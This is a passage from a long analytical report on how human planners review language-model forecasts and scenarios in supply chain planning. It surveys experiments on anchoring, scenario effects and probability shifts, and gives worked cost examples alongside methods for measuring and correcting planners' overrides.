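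Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. By 26 October 2026 it covered 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18). Only 171 results allowed the second comparison, and leaving out the outliers reduced the loss to −0.20. The results are fairly good evidence that more capable models have not removed the loss, but they don't prove that it has grown, because the intervals for the old and new AI overlap.

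In the newer analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, which fits the arithmetic of shared errors. People also gained more over working alone when the AI explained its answers. This doesn't necessarily contradict the experiments on rationales. If the AI is usually better than the person, following it more often raises her score, even when she also follows its mistakes. Both findings come from comparing different experiments, so other differences between those experiments could explain them.

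Results also vary widely around these averages. In the classroom game by Baek and colleagues, for example, students who had the final say did better on average than the model alone, and they ordered more than it recommended when deliveries went missing.

### What the remedies cost

Asking the planner for an estimate before she sees the model's number is the best-known remedy for anchoring. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which it reduced over-reliance. If asking first takes an extra minute per order and her time costs 40 an hour, it adds about 267 a month for 400 flagged orders or about 3,333 for all 5,000. If each correction saves 400, she would have to catch nine additional serious errors a month to justify asking first for all 5,000 orders.

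The form of the question matters too. A planner who writes down a total of 720 may then average it with the model's 1,000. Given the third experiment by Balakrishnan and colleagues, it is probably better to ask her, before showing the forecast, what she knows that the system may not and how many boxes to add or subtract for it. She would write "customer left, minus 280", and seeing the model's number would not change that adjustment. This combination of timing and question form still needs to be tested.

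Of the remedies discussed here, showing planners a system's past errors has the best workplace evidence. *Can Providing Algorithmic Performance Information Facilitate Humans' Inventory Ordering Behaviors?* reports two field experiments with managers who placed inventory orders with help from an algorithm (not a language model). Information about the algorithm's performance improved their orders, and unfavorable information helped more than favorable. The benefit was larger for products with low sales and high uncertainty, and for managers who had been performing poorly.

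This remedy takes little of the planner's time, but the company has to store every recommendation with its outcome, and the record becomes much less useful whenever the company changes the model. The remedy could also lead planners to override recommendations needlessly, since McKinley and colleagues found that people react more strongly to errors from a system labeled AI. Showing planners the average error for similar items over many months should be safer than showing them last month's worst miss.

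Several studies indirectly support showing sources instead of a persuasive summary. In the experiment by Balakrishnan and colleagues, people who saw the algorithm's inputs became better at deciding when to depart from it. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that professional radiologists did not improve on average when they saw an AI's predictions, but did when they received contextual information. For a planner, the equivalent would be the customer's e-mail itself.

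Understanding more about how a system works can also do harm. In *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*, DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) report a field experiment at a large fashion company, where an algorithm that employees could interpret led to worse decisions. That algorithm wasn't a language model, and seeing how a calculation works is different from seeing which e-mail a language model used. Reading sources also takes time, about 13 hours for 400 orders at two minutes each. It doesn't help when an e-mail is wrong and the planner already believes it.

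A related idea is to show people a language model's arguments for each of two possible answers. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants who saw both sets of arguments were more accurate when the model's own guess was wrong. This finding came from an exploratory analysis, and participants who worked with the model were not demonstrably more accurate than the model alone. Showing both sides would double a planner's reading, and a well-written case against a sound order could persuade her to change it.

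Varying the workload has the least evidence of any remedy. No experiment seems to have varied how many of a language model's recommendations planners review per hour and counted the errors they miss. A company could run one cheaply by assigning 20 orders an hour on some days and 60 on others. At the slower pace, reviewing 400 orders a month takes 20 hours instead of about 7, which costs an extra 533. If each correction saves 400, catching two more errors a month would cover the extra cost.

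A company can also cut the workload by letting the software act alone when its confidence is high. In the setting that Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky studied, the best policy was to automate those cases and send people the uncertain ones along with the AI's prediction. Most of the gain came from sorting the cases this way, and showing people the prediction added almost nothing. The drawback is that no one checks the confident mistakes. The model that forecast 1,000 boxes may well have had high confidence, because it had no record of the phone call.

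## How model-written scenarios change forecasts and the planner's job

A planner who receives a forecast of 1,000 boxes has one number to accept or change. With a scenario, she has to decide how seriously to take a story about how demand might rise to 1,400 or fall to 800. Companies used such stories long before language models. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) recounts the best-known case, in which planners at the oil company Shell described a cut in oil supply before the 1973 embargo, so its leaders had already thought through a disruption when one came.

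Traditional scenario planning needs a workshop of experts. It usually produces three to five scenarios, and few companies can repeat it whenever conditions change. According to UNSW Business School's *Tomorrow's decisions need yesterday's wisdom and today's AI*, a 20-minute conversation with AI can now produce a dozen. Planners still need time to read and check them.

### From a late delivery to a new plan

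A scenario in supply planning often starts with a trigger. Simchi-Levi and colleagues give the example of an alarm that a supplier's lead time has grown over several months. At the dishwasher-tablet wholesaler, the last three deliveries took seven weeks instead of five.

The language model then writes a story that explains the delay and continues it. The factory is short of an ingredient, so deliveries will take seven weeks until autumn. A competitor that buys from the same factory will run out, and some of its customers will turn to the wholesaler. The model next has to turn this story into figures that planning software can use. It sets the lead time at seven weeks and raises weekly demand from 100 boxes to 115. The software reruns the plan with the new figures and compares it with the old one:

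| | Current plan | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time | 5 weeks | 7 weeks |
| Weekly demand | 100 | 115 |
| Demand until a new order arrives | 500 | 805 |

Not counting safety stock, the wholesaler would need 305 more boxes in stock or on the way. The planner has good evidence for the late deliveries but perhaps none for the competitor's troubles. If she accepts only the longer lead time, she needs 200 more boxes. She can make that choice only if the system lists each changed figure separately, next to the part of the story it comes from.

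In a larger supply chain, the comparison covers more than stock. If a factory closes, the system that Simchi-Levi and colleagues describe returns a new plan with its cost, unmet demand and effect on profit. A solver does the calculation, as it does for planners' own what-if questions.

The step from story to figures is the hardest to check, and systems handle it differently. JD.com's forecasting model, which Han and colleagues describe, learns from past sales how much a planner's note should change the forecast, so the planner has no percentage to question. In a finance paper, *LLM-Generated Counterfactual Stress Scenarios for Portfolio Risk Simulation via Hybrid Prompt-RAG Pipeline* (2025), GPT-5.6 Luna or Llama 3.1 8B instead writes explicit changes in growth, inflation and interest rates, and a fixed formula converts them into investment losses. A reviewer can see every number, although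 some may have little basis. The paper warns that without such constraints, language models invent facts, contradict themselves and produce figures that drift.

### Weak links and familiar futures

Abdelwahed and colleagues list what scenario planners traditionally look for. A scenario should be possible, free of contradictions, relevant to the decision, and different enough from the company's expectations to make people think. The scenarios in a set should also differ in structure, so three versions of the same port closure count as one idea.

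The Polyscene paper points out that stories from language models read smoothly but are often inconsistent. Polyscene itself uses explicit rules and no language model. In the paper's Shell example, one rule prevents an oil embargo from continuing after the cartel behind it has broken up. Without a check like that, the factory in the tablets story could be closed in one paragraph and shipping in the next.

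Even a consistent story can lead to the wrong figures. Jang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What If TSF*, gave models the same history with different scenarios and compared each forecast with the one the model made without a scenario. The forecasts concerned natural gas prices, the value of the US dollar and support for political parties. The researchers checked four properties of the changes, here for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, alone and with the forecasting model Chronos-2 as a tool:

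| Property of the change | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with Chronos-2 |
|---|---|---|
| A scenario moves the forecast in the expected direction | 88% | 90% |
| Opposite scenarios move it apart | 85% | 84% |
| A stronger version of a scenario moves it further | 74% | 77% |
| An irrelevant scenario leaves it almost unchanged | 85% | 72% |

The forecasts usually changed in the right direction, but about a quarter of the time a stronger story didn't produce a clearly larger change. Adding the forecasting tool made the model more likely to react to irrelevant stories. Jang and colleagues also supplied descriptions of conditions that really occurred, which reduced GPT-4o's average squared error by 15 percent but improved only about two-thirds of the forecasts.

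Newer models probably do better, and a planner can run the same test on hers. She could ask for one scenario with a two-week delay and another with a four-week delay. If the longer delay doesn't call for more stock, she shouldn't trust either scenario.

Scenarios are most useful for events that the company hasn't experienced, but forecasts of those events are also the weakest. *WhatIf-Bench* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) tested models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on simulated data centers, power grids, road traffic and water networks. Each task contained a history in which certain inputs had changed, and the model had to forecast the effect of another change. The score was the percentage improvement over repeating the last value. Forecasting methods scored between 48 and 85 percent when the new change repeated an earlier one, but between −7 and 50 percent when it went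 beyond anything in the history. Scores fell further when several inputs changed at once.

The language models still predicted these unfamiliar events much better than simple regression did, and they improved when given more past events. The tasks used numbers instead of stories, and none involved product demand. But a supply chain scenario often combines changes in this way, such as a record delay with a price rise and a competitor's shortage.

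A language model may also fail to suggest unusual futures. Bok and Chua (2025), in *Reasoning Beyond the Obvious*, had 14 models read summaries of real company news and write branching timelines of what might follow. GPT-4o scored the timelines out of 10, and they averaged 7.8 for plausibility but 6.5 for novelty. Prompts full of business facts led to more original chains of events, while personal anecdotes led even the best models to write clichés. GPT-4o was also one of the 14 models, so its novelty scores deserve limited trust. None of the study's five scores measured whether the branches had sensible probabilities.

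Workers gave a similar verdict in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) when they rated 450 model-written scenarios about the risks of AI agents in their jobs. On average, they gave the scenarios 4.0 out of 5 for plausibility and about 3 for originality and rarity. Gemini 3 Flash, which rated a larger set, gave only 1.3 for rarity, so a company can't assume that a second model will judge scenarios as its planners would.

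Using several models may not widen the range of scenarios much. *IDEAFix* (2026) found that different models produced similar ideas even when the prompts encouraged novelty, and that the ideas leaned heavily toward digital technology. With three models, the wholesaler might get three scenarios about a cyberattack and none about its warehouse lease ending in June.

Rules can also miss disruptions. Using information from 1 January 2021, Polyscene produced scenarios that included the Suez Canal blockage of March 2021 and the diversion of ships from the Red Sea that began in December 2023. The scenarios did not include the factory stoppages that followed in January 2024.

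Even when a scenario covers an unusual event, the model may understate the uncertainty. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) compared human experts with language models that played experts. As the questions moved to AI capabilities nobody had yet observed, the humans allowed for more extreme outcomes, but the models did not. The study covered cyber risk rather than supply chains, but a model's worst case may also be too mild for a planner to use in setting safety stock.

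### Sixty-eight students and two opposing stories

Scenarios are supposed to make people consider a wider range of outcomes. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) tested this with human-written scenarios in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*. Their participants were 68 business students at Bilkent University who were completing a forecasting course.

Each student received graphs of 20 weeks of demand for six mobile phones and tablet computers. The students forecast demand for the next week, estimated the chance that demand would fall within 5 percent of their forecast, and decided how many units to make. One group worked from the graphs alone. A second group also read a mildly optimistic and a mildly pessimistic scenario for each product, and the third read strongly worded versions.

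The researchers had created the demand figures by adding random variation to a constant 125 units. The best forecast was therefore 125 for every product, and they measured errors from that number:

| | Students | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| No scenarios | 23 | 16.88 |
| Weak scenarios | 23 | 24.27 |
| Strong scenarios | 22 | 23.37 |
| Forecast Pro (statistical software) | | 10.67 |

Scenarios raised the error by about 40 percent. The small difference between weak and strong scenarios could be chance.

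The scenarios didn't reduce overconfidence either. If a student forecasts 140 and is 80 percent sure that demand will be between 133 and 147, the implied standard deviation is about 5.5. The true standard deviation was 12.5 for three of the products and 25 for the other three. In all three groups, the students' answers implied about 5 or 6 however much demand varied, and 402 of the 408 estimates were too low.

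The production decisions were also worse with scenarios. Expected sales were 665 units without scenarios, 628 with weak ones and 643 with strong ones, out of a possible 696. Goodwin and colleagues then replaced the students' forecasts with the software's and made every plan use the full production capacity. The groups no longer differed clearly, which suggests that the scenarios lowered expected sales by making the forecasts worse.

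Goodwin and colleagues think that two opposing scenarios made students' forecasts worse because students favored the one that matched the latest sales figure and discounted the other. For example, demand for one phone had just dropped to 99, from an average of about 122. The phone's pessimistic scenario described a dispute with the supplier of a key part, and its optimistic scenario described good reviews and a fair price. The supplier dispute seemed to explain the drop, which was actually random.

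Their statistical analysis supports this. For the products with steadier demand, the forecast moved by about 1.06 units without scenarios and 1.52 units with them for each unit of difference between the latest week's demand and the average. For this phone, the equation gives a forecast of about 99 without scenarios and 92 with them. The correct answer was 125.

This account is an inference from the forecasts, since the experiment didn't record which scenario each student relied on. The scenarios also contained no useful information about demand, which stayed at 125 whatever they described. A real supplier dispute can provide useful information, and a planner would be wrong to ignore it. The experiment is good evidence that irrelevant scenarios harm forecasts, but it can't show that relevant ones do. The students couldn't tell that these scenarios were useless, and rated them above 4 out of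 5 for usefulness in forecasting.

### Later experiments and the missing one

In two experiments reported in *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, Goodwin, Gönül and colleagues asked people to forecast product demand or a stock index on the assumption that a particular scenario would come true. People who had also seen an opposite scenario made more extreme forecasts for the original one and were more confident in them, although the opposite scenario described a different possible world and should have made no difference. A planner who asks for a best case and a worst case to get a balanced view may therefore exaggerate both.

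Önkal, Gönül and Goodwin (2023), in *Supporting Judgment in Predictive Analytics*, reviewed the research and found that scenarios had mixed value. Scenarios could lead people to underestimate uncertainty, but also to accept a forecasting model's number more readily. A new experiment with individuals and groups generally supported this. Readier acceptance could help planners who override sound forecasts. It is also a reason not to apply the 2019 result directly to planners, because most of them have a baseline forecast and the students in that experiment did not.

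There is little research on this question. *Introduction to the Special Issue on Judgment in Forecasting*, by Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, lists combining scenarios with forecasting among the topics missing from the issue's 21 articles.

No published experiment seems to have repeated the 2019 test with scenarios from a language model. *Leveraging Generative AI for Expanding Strategic Thinking* (Wu, 2025) compared an AI-assisted scenario workshop with a traditional one among 32 managers at three Taiwanese companies, but the reported results concern how managers perceived the process. In the experiment by Parra-Moyano and colleagues, the executives who consulted ChatGPT became overconfident about Nvidia's share price, but they had not received a set of scenarios.

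The effect could well be stronger with a language model. In the students' experiment, a story matched the latest sales figure by accident. A model that has the sales history can write a story to fit last week's drop, usually a plausible one. But a planner can also ask the model whether the drop is within the normal range, which isn't possible with a printed scenario.

### A five-point change in probability

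The effect of a scenario on an order depends mostly on the probability that the planner gives it. For next month, the wholesaler considers three scenarios. Demand is 800 boxes if a competitor cuts its price, 1,000 if nothing unusual happens, and 1,400 if the competitor runs out of stock. The probabilities are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. Each box short costs 6 and each box left over costs 2:

| Order | Cost if demand is 800 | Cost if demand is 1,000 | Cost if demand is 1,400 | Average cost |
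|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0 | 1,200 | 3,600 | 1,320 |
| 1,000 | 400 | 0 | 2,400 | 600 |
| 1,400 | 1,200 | 800 | 0 | 760 |

The average for an order of 1,000 is 0.3 × 400 + 0.2 × 2,400 = 600, which is the lowest.

Now the planner reads a detailed story about the competitor's shortage and comes to believe that the probabilities are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. With those probabilities, ordering 1,000 costs 1,040 on average and ordering 1,400 costs 560, so she orders 1,400. If the original probabilities were right, her choice costs the company an extra 160 a month on average. A colleague who checked her arithmetic would find no error.

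Her expected demand rose by only 10 percent, from 1,020 to 1,120 boxes, but her order rose by 40 percent. With these costs the critical fractile is again 0.75, so 1,400 becomes the best order as soon as the chance of the highest demand exceeds 25 percent. That chance started at 20 percent, so an increase of slightly more than five points is enough to raise the order to 1,400.

The jump is so sharp partly because the example allows only three levels of demand. If demand in each scenario varied around its level with a standard deviation of 100, the planner's change to the probabilities would still raise the best order substantially, from about 1,130 to 1,370.

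Leaving out the probabilities doesn't avoid the problem. Scenario planners traditionally don't rank their scenarios, and Abdelwahed and colleagues treat all scenarios in a set as equally plausible. This makes sense when the purpose is to widen a discussion, but a planner who has to place an order may give each of three unranked scenarios a probability of one-third, which would lead her to order 1,400 boxes.

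She could ask the language model for the probabilities, but they are easy to shift. In *OptimismBench* (2026), adding one sentence of good news raised the estimates of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet by 13 to 15 points, and a sentence of bad news lowered them by 7 to 10. A sentence of good news about the wholesaler could lift the 20 percent chance of high demand to 33 percent and change the order. Across five models, probabilities also moved the wrong way in 27 to 47 percent of cases when a stated cause grew stronger.

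Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured a model's inconsistency as the amount of money someone could be certain to win by betting against it. Suppose a model gives the wholesaler's three scenarios probabilities of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.35. Someone could sell the model three tickets for a total of 1.15, each paying 1 if its scenario happens. Only one ticket pays out, so the seller is sure to gain 0.15.

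This method doesn't require outcomes, so it suits scenarios, most of which never happen. Andrews and Sarkar applied it to events based on stock returns and found substantial inconsistency. Adding irrelevant details could increase the inconsistency about tenfold, which may be a problem for scenarios because they are full of details. A planner can at least check that the probabilities of a complete set of scenarios add up to 1, though consistent probabilities can still all be wrong.

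### Choosing assumptions and setting triggers

A planner who gets a single forecast of 1,000 mainly has to decide whether that number is right. If she gets scenarios instead, she has to decide which ones to keep, which figures to change, how likely each scenario is and what the company will do if one starts to come true.

Rejecting a story often takes knowledge that isn't in the data. If the planner knows that the competitor buys from a different factory, she can remove the extra demand from the seven-week scenario and cut the additional stock from 305 boxes to 200. She can't reject a story just because it is unlikely, since the 1,400 scenario affects the decision even at a probability of 20 percent.

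Whoever assigns the probabilities also has authority over the order. A sales manager who wants more stock no longer has to argue for 1,400 boxes, but can get the same order by arguing that the competitor's shortage is slightly more likely than the planner thinks, which sounds more modest. In *Supply Chain Planning 2026*, a Boston Consulting Group report, Garro, Caffrey and colleagues (2026) advise companies to define what AI may recommend, what it may carry out and when a person must approve. A company that orders from scenarios also has to define who sets the probabilities.

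UNSW Business School describes one procedure for deciding what to do with a finished scenario. Managers rate it from 1 to 5 on probability, effect on current business, urgency and disruption to strategy, and add the ratings. They then choose whether to act at once, schedule an action, prepare a contingency plan, watch for signals or ignore the scenario, taking into account how much risk the company can bear and is willing to take. Including "ignore" as an option is sensible because a model can write many scenarios quickly.

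Adding the ratings is less sensible, because a nearly impossible disaster rated 1, 5, 5 and 5 scores 16, while a very likely problem of medium size rated 5, 3, 3 and 3 scores 14. In the wholesaler's calculation, probability multiplies the cost, so a tiny probability can make even a large loss unimportant. The researchers developed the procedure in seven runs of an executive course and more than a dozen consulting sessions, which doesn't test whether it leads to better decisions.

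One of their examples shows how hard such a test would be. A manufacturer used AI to turn dull supply chain scenarios into a vivid story about a year-long blockade, and its executives finally invested in local suppliers. The investment may have been wise and overdue. But a vivid story doesn't make a blockade more likely, so they may instead have paid a lot to protect against something that was never likely.

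A trigger lets a company prepare for a scenario without paying for it immediately. Say that the wholesaler orders 1,000 boxes now and can later get 400 more by express delivery, for an extra 3 a box. If it always learns of the competitor's shortage in time, its average cost falls from 600 to

0.3 × 400 + 0.2 × 400 × 3 = 360

But a false alarm leaves it with 400 boxes that it paid extra for and can't sell at full price, which costs 400 × (2 + 3) = 2,000. If f is the chance of a false alarm in a month without a shortage, false alarms cost 0.8 × f × 2,000 on average. The trigger saves 240 before that cost, so it saves money overall only if f is below 15 percent.

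A rumor from a salesperson probably wouldn't meet that standard, while an out-of-stock notice on the competitor's website might. The planner has to choose the signal in advance, because once a scenario seems to be coming true, almost any news can look like confirmation. Language models aren't a safe substitute for a fixed trigger either, because most of the models Joo and colleagues tested overreacted strongly to typhoon warnings.

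### What has changed at companies so far

Few companies report much benefit from generative AI in planning. Garro and colleagues surveyed more than 180 planning leaders in the last quarter of 2025. Asked which technologies had delivered the most value, 74 percent named dashboards and reporting, about one in five named scenario planning and digital twins (computer simulations of a supply chain), and 7 percent named generative AI or agents. Planning teams still relied heavily on spreadsheets.

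The survey is now a year old, so the 7 percent has probably grown. The respondents were leaders, who may see the work differently from the planners who do it.

The report predicts that planners will spend less time combining numbers and more time on exceptions, trade-offs and coordination between departments. It recommends training them in data, scenario thinking and influencing colleagues. The prediction may be right, but the survey didn't measure this shift, and Boston Consulting Group earns money by helping companies make such changes. The report's main example is a consumer products company where AI adjusts forecasts within set limits for routine signals, such as weather and competitors' prices, and planners handle the rest. The report mentions measurable improvements in accuracy, service and stock levels but gives no figures.

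UNSW Business School cites a mid-2025 World Economic Forum and OECD survey of 167 foresight experts, 63 percent of whom used AI to develop scenarios. In the private sector, 93 percent said they had the skills to use AI in foresight work, compared with 53 percent in the public sector. The skill figures are self-assessments, and the respondents study the future for a living, so the survey is weak evidence about planners at a wholesaler.

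The measured changes are in time spent on analysis, which fell at both Microsoft and JD.com. Others have repeated these results less exactly. *Agentic AI Sustainability Assessment for Supply Chain Document Insights* (2025) reports that the JD.com system increased plan accuracy by 22 percent, but the original figure was the rise in the share of plans with only small deviations.

If data work used to take a planner ten hours a week, a 40 percent cut like JD.com's would free four hours, enough to review 12 scenarios at 20 minutes each. A model produces about that many in one conversation. The evidence above doesn't show that planners now spend the saved time on scenarios, or that companies need fewer planners.

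The evidence on staffing is especially weak. In the Boston Consulting Group survey, 23 percent of leaders put gaps in talent and workforce among their top three internal problems, while 78 percent chose inaccurate or misaligned forecasts. A company can't work out from these figures how many planners it will need or what to look for when it hires them.

### Reviewers who no longer forecast

A planner who has forecast promotions for ten years knows that a supermarket display might raise sales by 20 percent and almost never triples them. She learned this by entering a forecast, seeing the actual sales and occasionally having to explain the result in a meeting. If a language model writes the forecasts and scenarios, she gets less of this practice, and a new colleague may never get any. Reviewing scenarios can't replace it, because most scenarios never happen and so can't be compared with actual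 results.

The decline could also be hard to notice. If the model improves while the planner's judgment gets worse, the final forecasts may become more accurate every year. The company would discover the decline only when the model made a serious mistake and the planner approved it.

*Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* raises the concern that workers will lose skills, but it relies on workers' ratings of imagined risks, which can't show that anyone has lost a skill. No published study seems to have tracked planners' own forecasting accuracy before and after their company adopted a language model.

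Some parts of the old skill may also not be worth keeping. The students without scenarios had nearly completed a forecasting course, yet their error was almost 60 percent higher than that of ordinary software. Working planners, too, often change sound forecasts because they see patterns in random sales. A company may therefore benefit if its planners lose the habit of extending a line on a graph.

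The planner still needs to know the customers, the contracts and the usual size of events, both to reject a bad scenario and to ask for a good one. *AI-assisted scenario generation for strategic planning* (2023), an early article about ChatGPT, argues that the value of ChatGPT's scenarios depends largely on the user's ability to get useful raw material from it. Someone who has never handled a promotion, for example, may not think to ask whether the supermarket will stock up the week before.

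Planners could keep some of this knowledge by continuing to forecast a few items themselves before seeing the model's numbers. Twenty items a month, at three minutes each, would take an hour. Promotions and new customers would be better choices than items with steady sales, which software already forecasts well and from which the planner would learn little.

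## How to measure, limit and correct the review

A company can tell from its records how often planners change a model's numbers, but not whether the changes help. Asking the planners isn't reliable, because people tend to believe afterwards that their forecasts were more accurate than they were, as *Human judgment* points out. The company has to keep every version of each number and calculate whether the changes made it more accurate.

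### Twenty boxes better, four boxes worse

Suppose the wholesaler sells about 1,000 boxes of tablets a week across all its warehouses. For a year it saves three forecasts for each week: the baseline, the language model's revision and the planner's final number. Their mean absolute errors (MAEs) are 120, 100 and 104 boxes.

Value added by the model = 120 − 100 = +20

Value added by the planner = 100 − 104 = −4

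The planner's loss is an average over all weeks, including those in which she changed nothing. If she changed the forecast in half of the weeks, each change made it worse by 8 boxes on average.

When a warehouse runs out of stock, recorded sales are lower than demand, so a forecast that was too low looks accurate. The wholesaler should also estimate the missing sales before it scores the forecasts for those weeks.

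MAE treats a box short and a box left over as equally bad. Suppose a box short costs 6 and a box left over costs 2, and that each forecast was too low in half of the weeks and too high in the other half:

| | Baseline | After the model | After the planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes too low, half of the weeks | 140 | 120 | 60 |
| Boxes too high, other half | 100 | 80 | 148 |
| MAE | 120 | 100 | 104 |
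| Average weekly cost if the order equals the forecast | 520 | 440 | 328 |
| Average weekly cost with the best fixed buffer | 240 | 200 | 208 |

If the wholesaler orders exactly what is forecast, the planner's changes save it 112 a week, which reverses the verdict on her work. But she raised the model's forecast by 60 boxes in the weeks when it was too low and by 68 in the weeks when it was already too high. She couldn't tell which weeks would be busy and only added stock, which an ordering formula can do without her. When the wholesaler adds the best fixed buffer to each forecast, her version costs 8 more than the model's.

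A company should therefore put every version of the forecast through the same ordering formula before comparing costs. A planner's forecast can have a higher MAE than the model's and still lead to lower costs if she reduces the errors on the most profitable items, as the merchants at the auto-parts chain seem to have done. ASCM also recommends tracking customer service in volatile periods and whether the company keeps its stock under control without emergency shipments.

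### Why reviewed items look worse

A company can score the model's forecast and the planner's forecast for the same item. It can't do this with orders, because only one order goes to the supplier, and the stock left over from it affects the next order. Comparing the items planners reviewed with the items they didn't would be misleading instead of helpful, because planners pick the hard ones to review.

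Suppose ordering errors cost 10 a month on each of the wholesaler's 800 easy items, and would cost 60 a month on each of its 200 hard items without review. The planner reviews only the hard items and brings their cost down to 45 each. A manager who compares the two groups sees 45 with review and 10 without, and may conclude that the review is harmful, even though it saves 15 a month on each hard item.

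Comparing the same items before and after review can overstate the benefit of review. Planners often pick items to review after a bad month, and part of a bad month is usually bad luck, so the next month would probably have been better even without review.

### Leaving some orders unreviewed at random

To measure what the review achieves, a company can have software take the orders a filter has flagged as risky and send a random share straight to the supplier and the rest to the planner. On average the two groups are equally hard, so the difference in cost is an estimate of the review's effect. A company can test more than two arrangements this way. The retail field experiment by Revilla and colleagues distinguished automation, adjustable automation and augmentation.

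How many orders does this take? Let s be the standard deviation of the cost of an order, d the difference the company wants to detect, and h the share it leaves unreviewed. A rough formula for the total number of flagged orders is

N = 8 × (s / d)² / (h × (1 − h))

This gives about an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of size d at the usual 5 percent significance level. In the earlier example with the strong filter, the planner reviewed 400 flagged orders a month and lowered their average cost by about 46, or 44 after paying for her time. If s is 200:

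| Share left unreviewed | Flagged orders needed | Months | Orders left unreviewed | Savings given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,680 | 4.2 | 168 | 7,500 |
| 20% | 945 | 2.4 | 189 | 8,400 |
| 50% | 605 | 1.5 | 302 | 13,400 |

A share of 20 percent looks like a good compromise here, since compared with 10 percent it nearly halves the time and costs only 900 more. These are minimum numbers. If the review saves only half as much, the test needs four times as many orders. Ten orders for the same item also provide less information than ten orders for different items, because the same problem can affect all ten.

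To limit the damage while the test runs, the wholesaler should exclude any item whose shortage could stop a factory or harm a patient, though the result then won't apply to those items. It should keep automatic limits on order size for everything else and set in advance the total loss at which it will end the test.

Each item should stay in its group for several months, because this month's leftover stock affects next month's order. If the planner hears that a customer has gone bankrupt, she should be free to correct an unreviewed order, but the analyst must still count that order in the unreviewed group. Otherwise the hard cases will end up in the reviewed group. The planner's workload should also stay the same, because if she checks fewer orders more carefully, the test will overstate what ordinary review achieves.

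### Learning how much an override is worth

A company that keeps its planners' overrides can also use them to correct the next one. Suppose the planner made these changes to the model's forecast before four earlier promotions:

| Planner's change | Change that would have been right |
|---|---|
| +20 | +13 |
| +40 | +21 |
| +60 | +39 |
| +80 | +47 |

She was right about the direction every time but always went too far. A regression finds the straight line that fits these pairs best:

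right change = a + b × planner's change

Here a is 0 and b is 0.6. The next time the model forecasts 100 boxes and she enters 150, the system uses 100 + 0.6 × 50 = 130 boxes. A real system would need far more than four promotions to give values we could trust.

The weight b can be above 1. If a planner cuts the forecast by only a third of the loss on hearing that a customer has left, b should be about 3. For the merchants at the auto-parts chain, the published variance and covariance imply a b of about 0.87, so a correction would hardly have improved their forecasts.

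Brau, Aloysius and Siemsen (2023), in *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain*, tested a version of this method, which they call integrative judgment learning. Their regression also puts a weight on the system's forecast:

corrected forecast = a + b × system's forecast + c × planner's change

The software re-estimates a, b and c every period as new sales come in. In a variant called human-guided learning, the planner only signals that something unusual will happen, and the regression estimates the size of the effect from earlier signals. The patent application *Collaborative Human-Machine Learning System* (2025) reproduces the study in detail.

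In the laboratory, 353 American undergraduates forecast demand over 30 periods. Demand rose by 5 units a period with little random variation, but sometimes jumped by an extra 35 to 47 units. The system's forecast followed the trend perfectly but did not account for the jumps. Before each jump, the students received a warning and a range of possible sizes. Brau and colleagues then repeated the task with 95 students and much noisier demand.

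The field data came from planners at a large retailer between February and September 2020. The retailer had just introduced a machine-learning system (not a language model), and the planners could change its forecasts if they gave one of ten reasons. The analysis covers about 2.3 million weekly forecasts.

The errors in the table are MAEs divided by the average change in demand from one period to the next, so lower is better:

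| Method | Laboratory | Noisier laboratory | Retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| System's forecast alone | | | 1.02 |
| Person changes the forecast directly | 0.38 | 0.89 | 1.04 |
| Regression sets the weight of the person's change | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.96 |
| Person signals an event, regression sets the size | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.96 |

The other methods in the main laboratory test did worse than direct changes. For example, averaging the student's own forecast with the system's gave an error of 0.43.

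At the retailer, the planners' changes made the forecasts slightly worse, but using the same changes in a regression improved them. For the two most common reasons, discounted prices and phantom inventory (stock that exists only in the records), the signal that a planner had made a change worked better than the amount of the change. Planners made 190,935 changes for the first reason and 72,000 for the second, so the regression had plenty of examples. When a company has a long record of similar events, it may only need the planner to report that another one is coming.

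Some of the gain at the retailer may not come from the planners. The regression can also correct errors in the system's own forecast, and a new system in the first months of the pandemic probably made some. Brau and colleagues don't report a regression that leaves out the planners' changes, which would have separated the two effects. The laboratory results don't have this problem, because the system's forecast already accounted for the trend. But they cover only the periods with a jump, so they don't show how the method handles needless changes in ordinary periods.

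Other research points the same way. Fildes and colleagues found that a procedure for removing bias from adjusted forecasts made them better. At Canyon Bicycles, a machine-learning forecast had a 24 percent lower error than a purely human one, and adding the experts' forecasts as an input cut the error by a further 14 percent, according to *Predictably Unpredictable?*

### When the correction fails

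Brau and colleagues calculated the retailer's corrections after the fact, so its planners could not react to them. A planner who knows that the system uses only 60 percent of her change can enter +83 when she wants +50. If her judgment is no better than before, the right change is still about 30, and the forecast ends up 20 boxes too high. At the next update, the regression lowers her weight to 30 / 83, or 0.36, and she responds by entering +139, so the log no longer records the change she believes is right.

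Asking her only to signal whether an event is happening removes most of this temptation, because she can't exaggerate a yes. She can still report an event that isn't happening, but that is easier to check.

A new forecasting system can also make old weights wrong. The right weight for promotions may fall from 0.6 to nearly zero once a language model reads the customer's e-mails. The planner may react more strongly to the new system's errors if the system is labeled AI, as McKinley and colleagues found. The company should re-estimate the weights for each new model, and use none until it has enough data.

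A single weight also treats changes based on firm information the same as changes based on hunches. If half of the planner's changes come from phone calls with customers and half from a hunch about the weather, an average weight shrinks the useful changes too much and the others too little. Fitting a separate regression for each reason helps, and the retailer's data allowed this, but it doesn't help with an event that has never happened before. When the planner can document that a customer has left, the system should apply her change in full.

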